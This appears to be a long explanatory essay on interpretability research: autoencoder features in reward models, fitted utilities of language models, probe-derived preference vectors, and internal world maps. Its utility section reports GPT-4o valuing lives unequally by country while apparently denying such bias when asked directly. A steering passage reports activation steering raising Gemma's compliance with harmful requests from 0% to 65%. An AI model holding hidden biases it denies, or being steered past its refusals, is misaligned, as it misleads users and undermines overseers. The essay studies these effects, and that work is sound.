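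The published examples from reward models have similar problems. SARM gives the same sentence about reusable code as an example for two features, one labelled "calculations and programming" and the other "general advice". It also gives an offer to answer any other questions as an example for the feature labelled "ethical considerations". SAFER's top-ranked feature has a label about promoting harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, but its positive score of 0.59 means it was more active on the preferred responses. Perhaps it responds to any discussion of harm, including refusals. If so, someone who relied on the label would wrongly expect the feature to be more active on the rejected responses.

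The features also depend on choices made before training, such as the size of the dictionary. When Movva and colleagues increased the dictionary from 32 features to 128 on one dataset, the number of distinct, reliably labelled features rose from 24 to 72, but the larger dictionaries predicted people's choices no better. Zhang and colleagues found that tripling SARM's dictionary, from 8 to 24 times the width of the stream, changed its benchmark score by less than 1.5 points. We therefore can't use accuracy to determine which dictionary describes the network correctly, or whether any of them does.

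As another test, Movva and colleagues trained two autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points. A feature from one run generally had a close match in the other. This is encouraging, but they matched features by the similarity of their labels, and features that behave differently can have similar labels. In one case, they matched a feature for withholding guidance on wrongdoing in general with one for refusing advice about violence or murder. Dictionaries of 32 features may also be more stable than the much larger ones researchers use for reward models.

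Critics also point out that simpler methods often work as well. In Liu and colleagues' results, the same small network did slightly better with the whole stream than with the chosen directions on two datasets and equally well on the third. The researchers reply that the chosen directions are more reliable on new kinds of text. When they used each version to filter training data for a language model, the chosen directions improved results on all three tests by only 0.3 to 1.2 points. The two safety tests used about 1,000 examples each, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

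The best defense of autoencoders is that they can suggest explanations nobody had thought of. If researchers already know which property they want to detect, they can train a probe for it instead. Movva and colleagues cite an earlier paper that two of them co-wrote, whose title expresses this view: *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025).

In the paper's own tests, principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions of variation, produced only about 5 reliably labeled directions out of 32, compared with about 20 for the autoencoder. Of the autoencoder method's 50 top features, ten for each of five datasets, 43 significantly predicted people's choices, compared with 28 of 50 principles from a method that prompts a language model to propose them from individual pairs. That method also missed LMArena users' preference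 for unsafe answers.

An imperfect feature label can still suggest a useful experiment, and Movva and colleagues describe their labels as a starting point for looking at the data. For a reward model, researchers could follow up with a counterfactual rewrite that adds the labelled property to a response, or an intervention that suppresses the feature. The evidence for an explanation would then come from those tests.

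### What remains unexplained in SARM

If we rebuilt the invented reward model as a SARM and it still gave a gap of 2, the last step would no longer have an unexplained 35%. The gap would be the exact sum of each feature difference multiplied by its weight. That sum might be long, because with 192 features active on each response, as many as 384 could differ between the two. The ten features that Zhang and colleagues describe have weights of similar size, between 0.00035 and 0.00089, so we see no sign there that a few features dominate.

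However, SARM moves most of the difficulty of explaining a score into the features. Half of the original network, 16 layers in the larger version, still computes each activation, and the score formula doesn't describe how. A feature would be labeled "states the correct capital" whether those layers had retrieved a stored fact or responded to encyclopedic wording.

Training may also change what the features represent. The autoencoder learned its dictionary from the original language model, but reward training then changed the layers below the encoder to predict people's preferences. Nothing in that training requires a feature to keep its original meaning. Because Zhang and colleagues wrote their labels after training, the labels describe the finished model. But Zhang and colleagues don't report how well the dictionary still reconstructs the altered activations, which would be one way to check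 whether its directions still fit the network.

SARM narrows the problem because researchers can ask why one feature is more active on one sentence than on another, instead of having to explain a score that could depend on anything in the stream. They could run the earlier checks on the feature instead of the score, using Wellington and Auckland or the sentences about Australia's largest city. To find out what sets the feature's activation, they would have to trace the computation back through the layers below it.

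## Language models' own choices and the internal direction that tracks them

A reward model gives each response a score, which researchers can trace back through the network. A language model doesn't produce a number for how strongly it prefers one outcome or task to another, so researchers construct one by offering it many pairs of options and finding values that reproduce its choices. They can then look for those values in the network's activations.

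### From choices to a fitted utility

For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They showed two outcomes at a time to 18 open and 5 proprietary language models, asked each model which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options. From the answers, they estimated the probability that a model would choose one outcome over the other.

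They then described each outcome's utility by a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where Φ turns any number into a probability using the normal curve. This is called a Thurstonian model. It resembles the Bradley-Terry formula for reward models, but each option has its own variance. A fitting procedure adjusts the means and variances until the formula matches the recorded choices as closely as possible, and the mean is the outcome's fitted utility. Only differences between utilities matter, as with rewards.

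Suppose we ask a language model to choose which of two city guides to write, and the square root in the formula is always 1. If the model chooses Canberra over Sydney 84% of the time, Canberra's utility is 1 higher than Sydney's. If it chooses Sydney over Melbourne 69% of the time, Sydney's utility is 0.5 higher than Melbourne's. Canberra's utility is therefore 1.5 higher than Melbourne's, so the fit predicts that the model will choose Canberra over Melbourne 93% of the time, and we can test this on new trials. If the model usually chose Melbourne over Canberra, its choices would form a cycle, and no set of utilities could reproduce all three.

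Such cycles were rarer in models that scored higher on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and made up less than 1% of the sampled triples for the largest models. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models' choices. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

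Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models. Their results show that large models rank outcomes consistently, but we can't tell from consistency what a ranking is based on. If a program always chose the option that came first in the alphabet, its choices would contain no cycles, and a utility function could fit them perfectly.

### Exchange rates between lives

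The most widely alarming results concern human lives. Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of lives and the country, and fitted a curve for each country X:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X.$$

N is the number of lives, a is how strongly utility depends on that number, and b is the country's starting level. An exchange rate is the ratio at which two outcomes have equal utility. If countries X and Y share the same a, then M lives in Y match N lives in X when

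$$\frac{M}{N} = \exp\left(\frac{b_X - b_Y}{a}\right).$$

GPT-4o's utilities equated roughly ten lives in the United States with one in Japan. They also ranked lives in Pakistan above those in China, and lives in China above those in the United States. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny favouring any country's population if asked directly.

We should be careful in interpreting the size of these ratios, because a large one can mean either that the country matters a lot to the choice or that the number of lives matters little. In the formula, a ratio of ten requires a difference in b of 2.3 times a. If the model's choices depended half as strongly on the number of lives, a would halve, and the same difference in b would give a ratio of a hundred.

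### Order, labels and wording

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) cites *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) for the warning that the format of the questions strongly affects what studies of language models' preferences measure.

The order of the options has an especially large effect. When Buchanan and Foster offered twelve models a choice between two identical portfolios, nine put, on average, more than 95% of the probability on one label. Six of the seven open models leaned towards the first option. Yet once the researchers corrected for position, the same models passed 86% to 100% of the tests for cycles, so strong position bias doesn't mean the rest of a model's choices are random.

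Mazeika and colleagues also found order effects, but they interpret them as expressing indifference. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever was listed first. It chose $10,000 over the car in both orders, and the car over $1,000 in both orders. Averaging over the two orders turns "always A" into an even split, and the fitted utilities then predicted held-out choices better.

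A fixed bonus for one label would produce the same pattern, but then a model could have a preference and still always answer "A". Suppose a model's log-odds favour one option by 1, and label A adds 5. The model chooses its preferred option 99.8% of the time when that option is A and 1.8% of the time when it is B. The average is 51%, which looks like indifference, although without the bonus the model would choose that option 73% of the time. Buchanan and Foster avoid this problem by correcting the log-odds instead of averaging the choices. In this example, the log-odds for label A are 6 in one order and 4 in the other, and half the difference is 1, the true preference. However, the developers of many proprietary models don't reveal the probabilities this requires.

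Mazeika and colleagues tested other changes on GPT-4o and its smaller version. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, rephrased the questions, relabelled the options and placed the questions inside long software logs. The fitted utilities correlated strongly across all these versions, which is good evidence that the rankings aren't just noise. But the outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Utilities over such a wide range will correlate strongly even if the smaller differences between outcomes shift, and exchange rates depend on those smaller differences.

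Position bias also can't explain why GPT-4o favoured one country over another, because each country appeared equally often in both positions. The evidence is therefore stronger for which countries GPT-4o prefers than for how strongly it prefers them.

### Whether preferred outcomes improve a model's work

A stable ranking might still not influence what a model does outside the questionnaire. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this by offering models their preferred outcomes as prizes. They first fitted utilities for seven newer models, using religions, animal species, countries and policies. The utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a plainer summary of the study, reports that these models ranked the lives of people from sub-Saharan Africa far above those of people from Western Europe.

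The researchers then asked each model to enter a writing competition. A typical prompt asked for an essay on bicycle lanes and promised that, if the essay won, a sponsor would fund a project to save 60 giant pandas. In each pair of prompts, one prize came from the top third of that model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three language models judged the two pieces of writing without seeing the prizes. The researchers made 8,400 such comparisons. They also tested whether other changes to the prompt affected quality. The table shows how often the judges preferred the version named in the first column, leaving out ties:

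| Version | All tasks | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-utility prize, against low-utility prize | 51.2% | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% |
| Told to make a great effort, against not told | 76.8% | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% |
| Called "world-class", against "skilled" | 61.2% | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% |
| Harmful prize, against no prize | 40.5% | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% |

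The 95% interval for the high-utility prizes runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any average benefit is small. The prizes didn't reliably help in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas effort instructions helped in 25. Larger differences in utility didn't help either, and the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives produced no better work than a prompt with no prize.

One commenter on *Do LLMs Have Desires?* suggested that the models could tell that the prizes were fake. The reply was that harmful prizes offered in the same kind of prompt lowered the quality of the work, and that the models' written reasoning rarely expressed suspicion. The drop in quality shows that models take some account of the prize, but training to avoid helping with harm could explain it, and no attractive prize in the experiment improved the work. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a model that doesn't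 care about giant pandas from one whose effort never depends on prizes. The prompt also told models to focus solely on the essay topic.

Another commenter pointed to *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), which found that models tended to choose the tasks they rated as more motivating and to do better on them. The reply was that a model's rating of a task may partly predict how well it will do it. Zhou and Ackerman avoid this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the prize. They also cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

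These findings are consistent if fitted utilities predict what a model chooses but not how hard it works. Zhou and Ackerman's result is a good reason not to infer that a model will pursue the outcomes it ranks highly. The choices are still real, though, so we can ask which internal computation produces them.

### A direction that predicts choices between tasks

Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes to predict fitted utilities from a model's activations as it read a single outcome. In larger models, these probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. But if a model usually prefers maths problems, a probe that only detects maths will also predict many of its choices.

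Gilg and colleagues wanted to distinguish a description of a task from an evaluation of it. For example, calling an ice cream cold describes it, while calling it good evaluates it. They expected an evaluation to predict choices on unfamiliar topics, change when the model's preferences change, and affect what the model chooses.

They used 6,000 tasks, including real questions to chatbots, maths problems and harmful requests. Two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, had to choose one of two tasks and complete it, so these choices had a consequence within the conversation. The researchers fitted utilities to the choices, then gave the models each task alone and recorded the residual stream x near the end of the user's message. A linear probe predicted the utility as

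$$\hat{\mu} = w \cdot x + b.$$

The preference vector is w. The probe learned from one task at a time, so it could not have learned to detect the result of a comparison.

For tasks outside the training set, the correlation between predicted and fitted utilities was 0.867 in Gemma and 0.943 in Qwen. When the researchers left a whole topic out of the training data and tested the probe on it, the correlations were 0.834 and 0.872. In both models, the probe did better than one trained on the output of a separate text-embedding model. So the preference vector represents more than which topics the model prefers.

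### Preferences that change with the prompt

Gilg and colleagues also added instructions such as "you adore cheese" and "you hate cheese". These changed how often the models chose tasks about cheese, and the changes in the probe's predictions correlated with the changes in choices at about 0.95. The correlations were still 0.86 and 0.88 in two harder tests, which used tasks that mixed two subjects, such as a maths problem about cheese. In one of these tests, the instructions combined a love of one subject with a dislike of the other.

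In the most precise test, the researchers changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography so that the character either loved or disliked a particular subject. They then compared the probe's scores for 50 tasks under the two versions. The score for the task about that subject changed the most in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen. This is strong evidence that the probe responds to more than the task itself. However, it could still be tracking what the described character would like, which partly involves understanding the prompt.

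A prompt describing an evil character gave a stricter test, because that character's choices differ greatly from the ordinary assistant's. In Gemma, the two sets of utilities had a correlation of −0.146. A probe that predicted only the assistant's preferences should have about the same correlation with the evil character's utilities, but this probe's predictions had a correlation of +0.243. The vector therefore carries some information that applies to both characters, though the predictions account for only about 6% of the variation in the evil character's utilities.

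Gilg and colleagues then compared responses that complied with harmful requests with responses that completed matching harmless tasks. Under the ordinary assistant, Gemma's probe scored the harmful responses 4.52 lower. Under the evil prompt, it scored them 1.15 higher, while the text-embedding baseline still scored them lower. The reversal appeared only when the researchers read the probe at the end of Gemma's response. At the end of the user's message, the difference shrank but did not reverse.

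*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier write-up of the same project, reported a correlation of −0.16 for a character with the same name and nearly the same description. The earlier probe read a slightly different token and used different task samples. The later result may be better, but the change of sign suggests that transfer to this character is fragile.

Probes transferred more reliably to other characters. The researchers trained a probe on each of seven characters, including the assistant, and tested it on the other six. In all 42 cases, the probe did better than the similarity between the two characters' preferences would suggest. But when neither character was the assistant, the probe's predictions usually correlated more strongly with the preferences of the character it was trained on (0.674 on average) than with those of the character it was tested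 on (0.43). The representation seems to be partly shared across characters and partly specific to each one.

### Steering the choice

Gilg and colleagues tested whether the preference vector affects choices by adding it to the residual stream at the words of one task and subtracting it at the words of the other, at layer 23 of Gemma's 62 layers. They scaled the vector to a fraction c of the stream's average length.

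Across 150 pairs, Gemma chose the favoured task about 99% of the time at c = 0.06 and about 1% of the time at c = −0.06. A random direction of the same size had no effect. Changing only one task's words had about half the effect. The researchers chose the range of c after seeing these results, which makes the exact endpoints less convincing, but that choice can't explain such a large difference between the preference vector and a random direction.

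The earlier write-up also added the direction to one task and subtracted it from the other, but this changed the probability of choosing a task by only about 17 percentage points. In the later experiment, the comparable change from steering in one direction is about 49 points, measured from the probability without steering, which is 50% because the experiment averages over both orders.

The increase most likely comes from the change of layer. The earlier direction came from layer 31, near where probes predict utilities best, but a later sweep showed that steering works mainly between layers 17 and 26, with a peak at 23. By layer 31, the network may already have extracted the relevant information from the words of the two tasks. The earlier figure also came from a steering strength of c = 0.03, half the maximum in the later experiment. The choice of pairs doesn't explain the increase, because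 the earlier experiment used 300 borderline pairs, on which Gemma chose each task between 20% and 80% of the time, and these should have been easier to shift. Nobody has varied the layer, strength and pairs one at a time to measure how much each contributed.

Steering in favour of harmless tasks also made the evil character choose them. This is evidence against the idea that the vector only makes Gemma follow its instructions more closely. But the vector affects more than choices between tasks. Adding it throughout the text at c = 0.05 raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, while subtracting the same amount made the model refuse some harmless ones. "Willingness" might therefore describe the direction just as well as "preference" does.

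### Results for Qwen

The two models gave similar results when researchers only read the vector, but not when they added it to the activations:

| Test | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation on new tasks | 0.867 | 0.943 |
| Correlation on new topics | 0.834 | 0.872 |
| Difference between true and false statements (Cohen's d) | 1.9 | 1.27 |
| Biography test | 36 of 40 | 26 of 28 |
| Evil prompt reverses the harmful–harmless difference | At the end of the response only | No |
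| Change in choice between c = −0.05 and c = 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

Gilg and colleagues tried steering at six of Qwen's layers. At layer 38, where the probe was most accurate, the total change never exceeded 0.17, even with c as high as 2. The pilot used only ten pairs, so it can't rule out a small effect, but an effect like Gemma's would have been easy to see.

One possible reason is that Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many small subnetworks. Gilg and colleagues cite evidence that steering with a single direction works less well in such models. Another is that Qwen's choices may not depend on this direction. The evidence therefore shows that Qwen's activations contain information about preferences, but not that the network uses it in this form.

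Qwen also gave a negative result when the researchers changed its weights instead of its prompt, by training a copy to behave sadistically. The predictions of a probe trained on the ordinary assistant correlated at −0.10 with the sadistic copy's utilities, and those of a probe trained on the copy correlated at +0.05 with the assistant's. Such training may create a partly separate representation, but it doesn't always, since a similar probe in a small Llama model transferred to all eleven characters that other researchers had trained into its weights.

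### Why the preference vector is not an explanation

In Gemma, the preference vector predicts new choices and can control them. A natural guess is that the network reads the value of each task along w and chooses the larger one. If h_A and h_B are the streams for the two tasks, the log-odds of choosing A would be

$$g = k\,(w \cdot h_A - w \cdot h_B),$$

where k is a positive number. This would explain both the probe and the steering results. It also makes another prediction. If we delete w from the stream, both values become zero, so the choice should depend only on the order of the tasks. About half of the original choices should then change.

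Gilg and colleagues deleted the vector at every token, including at layer 23, and 98% to 99% of the choices stayed the same. Deleting random directions left only 75% to 96% the same. The simple account is therefore wrong, unless later layers can rebuild the missing information. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the choice depends on many other directions, or that one direction among 5,376 is too small to matter. The second suggestion is hard to reconcile with the results for random directions, which were just as small but changed more choices when deleted.

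Steering shows that Gemma's later layers respond to a large push along w, but this doesn't mean that Gemma's choices usually depend on w. When w is deleted, Gemma still makes almost all of its usual choices. Gilg and colleagues claim only that such a direction exists, not that it is unique or necessary.

The results also don't show what computes the value. A probe on layer 2 already predicts utilities with a correlation of about 0.6, and probes on later layers gradually become more accurate until the middle of the network. No single layer stands out as the place where the model turns a description of a task into an evaluation. An explanation would have to identify the attention heads and MLPs that combine, for example, "cheese" in the task with "you hate cheese" in the prompt, and show that changing them changes the value as predicted.

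We also don't know how Gemma compares two values, although activation patching gives a clue. The researchers ran Gemma on two tasks, saved the stream at the token that ends the user's message, and inserted it into a run with the same tasks in the opposite order. Doing this at every layer at once changed the choice in 57% of cases. Patching one layer at a time had almost no effect up to layer 24 or from layer 35 onwards, but patching any one of layers 28 to 34 changed more than half of the choices.

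Suppose Gemma prefers writing a guide to Canberra over one to Sydney, whichever comes first in the prompt. We save the token's activations from a run in which Canberra comes second, then insert them into a run in which Canberra comes first. If Gemma now chooses Sydney, the activations must have carried something like "choose the second task", because a high value for Canberra would have made it choose Canberra again. So by these layers the network seems to have finished the comparison and stored the position of the preferred task, at least in part.

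The position signal can't fully explain the changed choices. In a smaller set of runs, the same patch changed 84% of choices, but only 31% when the researchers replaced both tasks with unrelated ones. Gilg and colleagues conclude that the token also carries the identity of the preferred task. That doesn't explain the extra changes in a case like Canberra and Sydney, where such a signal would work against a change. Perhaps Gemma's preference between the new tasks was strong enough to outweigh the inserted signal. In any case, the experiment shows where Gemma holds a result, but not how it calculated that result from the two tasks.

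The same limits apply to factual preferences. The preference vector scores true statements higher than false ones in both models, so it would probably score "The capital of Australia is Canberra" above the sentence naming Sydney. The text-embedding baseline separated true and false statements about as well. When a prompt described a compulsive liar, the difference between true and false statements in Gemma reversed, from 1.9 to −1.84, although the facts had not changed. The vector therefore seems to reflect the value of a fact in the current context, and some other part of the network must supply the fact that Canberra is the capital.

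## Whether language models contain a map of the world

Geography is a convenient case for studying preferences because we know the right answers. Given a latitude and longitude, a language model can prefer the word "Land" or the word "Water", and we can check the choice against an atlas. *How Does a Blind Model See the Earth?* (2025), by a blogger who writes as henry, measured this preference at points all over the globe and plotted the results. Many of the plots are recognisable as world maps, but they don't show that the network contains a map or uses one to answer.

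### Asking about every point on the globe

For each point, henry gave a model the coordinates and told it to reply with only one of the two words. The map plots the probability of "Land" divided by the combined probability of the two words. For models whose developers don't release these probabilities, henry usually asked each question four times and used the share of "Land" answers. At a spacing of 2 degrees, one map takes 16,200 points, each asked about separately.

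Larger models generally produced better maps. The smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 series, with half a billion parameters, answered "Land" everywhere. A version three times as large put land mainly in the north-east and water in the south-west. At 7 billion parameters, the Americas and the region around Australia appeared as rounded blobs separate from Eurasia, and larger versions added rough shapes for Africa and South America. These comparisons are by eye, because henry chose not to score the maps.

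A model that had only memorised the positions of cities should produce spikes of land around them rather than smooth blobs. henry therefore takes the blobs as a sign that the models have some internal notion of distance and of continents. Several readers objected that the training text must contain many coordinates, in Wikipedia articles and in public databases of place names. The reply was that the exact question about land and water is very unlikely to appear in that text.

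That reply doesn't fully answer the objection. Suppose the training text gives 15° N, 12° E and 15° N, 14° E as the positions of two towns. A model could classify 15° N, 13° E as land by interpolating between the numbers, without representing Africa. Interpolation would also produce smooth blobs, so the blobs are evidence against a lookup table of exact points but not against interpolation. One of the mid-sized Qwen maps contains a cross along the points where latitude and longitude are the same number. No coastline follows those lines, so the model must be responding partly to the digits.

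The maps could also understate what a model has learned. As one reader pointed out, a person might draw a good map from memory and still struggle to say what lies at 40° S, 70° W. Similarly, a model may answer badly because it hasn't connected the coordinates to the geography it has stored.

Further training can also change the map a model produces. The chat-tuned version of one OpenAI model produced a very different map from the original, and henry could not explain why. A retuned version of a 405-billion-parameter Llama model changed much less, mainly by becoming more confident. One reader compared the OpenAI result to turning up the contrast and brightness of a photograph.

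We can make that suggestion precise. Let g be the log-odds of "Land" at a point, and suppose that chat tuning changes it to 2g + 2:

| Point | Log-odds before | P(Land) before | Log-odds after | P(Land) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inland | 1.5 | 0.82 | 5 | 0.99 |
| On the coast | 0 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Open sea | −1.5 | 0.18 | −1 | 0.27 |

The new map would have more land and sharper edges, but the model would still rank the points in the same order. The added 2 is a fixed bonus for the word "Land", like the bonus for the label "A" in choices between outcomes. We could test this idea by comparing how the points rank in the two maps. If the order changed substantially, tuning must have altered more than a general leaning towards "Land".

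### Reading coordinates from a place name

Researchers can avoid the problem of interpolating between digits by giving the model only a name. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of places through Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. At each layer they saved the residual stream at the last token of the name, then trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude:

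$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \; \lVert Y - AW \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2.$$

Each row of A is the stream for one place, and the same row of Y holds that place's true coordinates. The first term penalises inaccurate predictions. The second penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit accidents of the training examples. The probe then predicts the coordinates of places it wasn't trained on.

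The usual score for such predictions is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2},$$

where y is the true value, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1. Guessing the average latitude for every place scores 0, and doing worse than that gives a negative score. On a dataset of almost 40,000 places around the world, Gurnee and Tegmark reported 0.881 for the smallest Llama 2 model, 0.896 for the middle one and 0.911 for the largest.

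They also identified what they called space neurons. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes these as individual neurons that reliably encode coordinates, and adds that the representations held up when the prompt changed. A single neuron is in one respect stronger evidence than a probe, because the model's own training set the neuron's weights, whereas researchers fit a probe's thousands of weights to the coordinates. But like a probe, the neuron could be tracking something else that varies with longitude, such as the local language, and only an intervention would show whether later layers use the neuron's output.

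On a flat map, longitude also jumps from 180° to −180° in the middle of the Pacific, so neighbouring islands can have opposite values. The blog post *There is a globe in your LLM* (jacob_drori, 2024) avoids this jump by training probes on a Llama 3 model to predict positions in three dimensions. The average error was 535 miles, measured straight through the Earth. This is weaker evidence for a globe than it looks, because jacob_drori had first removed about 7,000 of the 40,000 places because the model could not name their country. The next experiments show that knowing the country accounts for much of a probe's accuracy.

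### How much location is in the company a word keeps

One comment on the globe was that much simpler models might do something similar, because nearby places appear in similar texts. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested this by running the same kind of probe on static word embeddings, which give each word a fixed vector learned from the words that tend to occur near it. If a place name has several words, the experiment averages the words' vectors, so no network processes the name.

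Probes on three sets of static embeddings reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 on the places that Gurnee and Tegmark had used. Barenholtz looked for words whose vectors resemble those of places in particular parts of the world. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", western ones to names of American universities, and southern ones to "dengue" and "mozambican". A probe can estimate a coordinate by adding up hundreds of such associations, even though none of these words contains one.

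Averaged word vectors have an obvious handicap. "Sydney" could mean the Australian city, the smaller Sydney in Canada or a person, and all three share one vector. So Barenholtz also used static entity vectors, which assign a separate vector to each Wikipedia article. Their training predicts the words around links to the article and the other articles it links with. The table compares them with two language models on the places that have such a vector:

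| Source of the vectors | R² (latitude / longitude) | Median error | Correlation within countries (latitude / longitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged GloVe word vectors | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Static entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 / 0.13 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 |

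The entity vectors match Pythia on R², but Pythia's median error is less than half theirs. R² squares each error, so a few places put on the wrong continent can cancel out improvements to hundreds of others. Pythia seems to place most names fairly accurately and a minority very badly, while the entity vectors' errors are more similar in size.

Llama does better on every measure, and most of its advantage comes from what its layers do with a place name rather than from richer vectors for individual tokens. When Barenholtz averaged Llama's input embeddings over all the tokens in a name, the probe reached only 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude. The layers could be identifying which place the name refers to, retrieving more detailed associations, or computing something like a position.

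### Why naming the country is almost enough

A probe can have a high R² for latitude even if it fails to place cities correctly within a country. Take the latitudes of Canberra (−35.3), Sydney (−33.9), Oslo (59.9) and Bergen (60.4). Suppose a probe identifies only each city's country and predicts the average latitude of that country's two cities, −34.6 for Australia and 60.15 for Norway. Its squared errors add up to about 1.1, while the squared distances of the four latitudes from their overall average add up to about 8,979, so R² is 0.9999. Yet the probe predicts the same latitude for Canberra and Sydney. Another probe that got the Norwegian cities exactly right but swapped Canberra and Sydney would still score 0.9996.

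The real data show much the same pattern. In Barenholtz's analysis, guessing the average position of each place's true country explains 96% of the variation in latitude (an R² of 0.96) and 97% in longitude, which is better than any of the language models. Removing all detail within countries even improves Llama's predictions. Replacing each prediction with the average prediction for the place's true country raises R² from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and to 0.94 for longitude.

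The probe does badly within countries, where a correlation of 0.36 means that it accounts for about 13% of the variation in latitude. Barenholtz argues that a map should help most with ordering places within a country, whereas word associations mainly help with sorting places into countries, since a country's places share a language, a currency and institutions.

However, another result in the same paper suggests that these correlations understate what Llama's activations contain. A probe trained to reduce total error mostly learns to tell countries apart, because differences between countries account for nearly all the error. Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that a linear model could predict from the country, then trained a new probe on the remainder. Its correlations within countries were 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, much higher than the original probe's. They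 fell only to 0.46 and 0.39 when Barenholtz also removed what the remainder shared with static embeddings. So Llama's activations hold a moderate amount of information about where places are within a country, much of which a linear model can't recover from averaged word vectors.

A harder test is to leave a whole continent out of the probe's training, and every representation failed it. For Llama, R² fell to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, worse than always guessing the average. With Oceania left out, the median error in longitude was 148°, about the difference in longitude between Sydney and Paris.

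This result counts against a simple map with one fixed direction for latitude and another for longitude, but not against every kind of map. A probe trained without the Americas has almost no examples from the western half of the world, so it has to extrapolate far beyond its training data. Even if the network arranged places perfectly on a curved surface, a linear rule fitted to one part of that surface could fail elsewhere. Repeating the test with the three-dimensional coordinates of a globe would help distinguish these possibilities.

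Barenholtz concludes that a probe's accuracy on new places is not enough to distinguish a map from a large set of associations, but doesn't claim that language models lack a model of the world. The entity vectors in the comparison have an advantage, because they start with the correct place already identified and learn from Wikipedia, which also supplied the dataset. But averaging word vectors ignores word order and probably understates what word associations can do. The largest network tested has 7 billion parameters, so larger ones may contain finer maps. The paper also leaves aside evidence from neurons and interventions.

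### Networks trained on a small world

Researchers have much better evidence of spatial structure in networks trained on a restricted world. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next turn in simulated taxi rides through Manhattan, given the origin, the destination and the turns so far. The best transformer chose a legal turn 99% of the time. But when the researchers drew the street map implied by its routes, the map was full of streets that don't exist, and they concluded that the transformer had not recovered the real map.

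In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the same network. For each of about 4,500 intersections, they averaged the network's activations over the moments when the taxi was there, which gave one direction, or feature, per intersection. A linear probe on these features predicted the latitude and longitude of new intersections with an R² of 0.988.

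An untrained network with random weights reached 0.534. Similar inputs tend to produce similar activations even in such a network, and rides through neighbouring intersections probably have much in common. The score is close to that of static embeddings on world places. In both cases, about half of the variation in location could be predicted without any learning by the network under study.

Beckmann and colleagues tested whether the network uses its intersection features by editing the taxi's apparent position. They subtracted the feature of its current intersection and added that of another intersection one move from the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network then chose the move that would reach the destination from the new position. It never chose that move without an edit, and it chose it in 8% of trials with the features of random intersections.

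They also found a goal compass, a circular pattern in the residual stream that represents the direction from the taxi to its destination. Setting the compass to a chosen direction made the taxi travel that way, with a median deviation of 18° over 12 moves. Deleting the compass left the turns legal but made the taxi much worse at reaching distant destinations.

Beckmann and colleagues acknowledge that neither experiment shows the network using the latitude and longitude that the probe reads. The network could navigate with a record of which turns are legal at each intersection and an estimate of the destination's direction. It must compute that direction from something, and the spatial layout is a natural candidate. Researchers could test this by shifting an intersection's features along the probe's latitude direction and checking whether the compass turns by the right amount.

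The study also explains how a network with an accurate map can produce impossible routes. The features for thousands of intersections overlap, because 90% of their variation lies in just 244 dimensions. On long and unusual rides, the signal for the true position weakens and a competing intersection can become more active, so the network sometimes picks a turn that is legal at a different intersection. Strengthening the signal for the correct position after every move raised the share of rides without illegal turns from 91.5% to 97.3%. This is a good reason not to judge a language model's internal geography from its land and water map alone, since a ragged coastline might come from a poor internal map or from trouble locating a point on a good one.

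Whether a network forms an accurate map depends on its training data. The successful taxi network learned from random walks. When Beckmann and colleagues trained a network on shortest routes, they could reliably identify only 13% of intersections from its activations, compared with 99.6% for random walks, though it still had a working compass.

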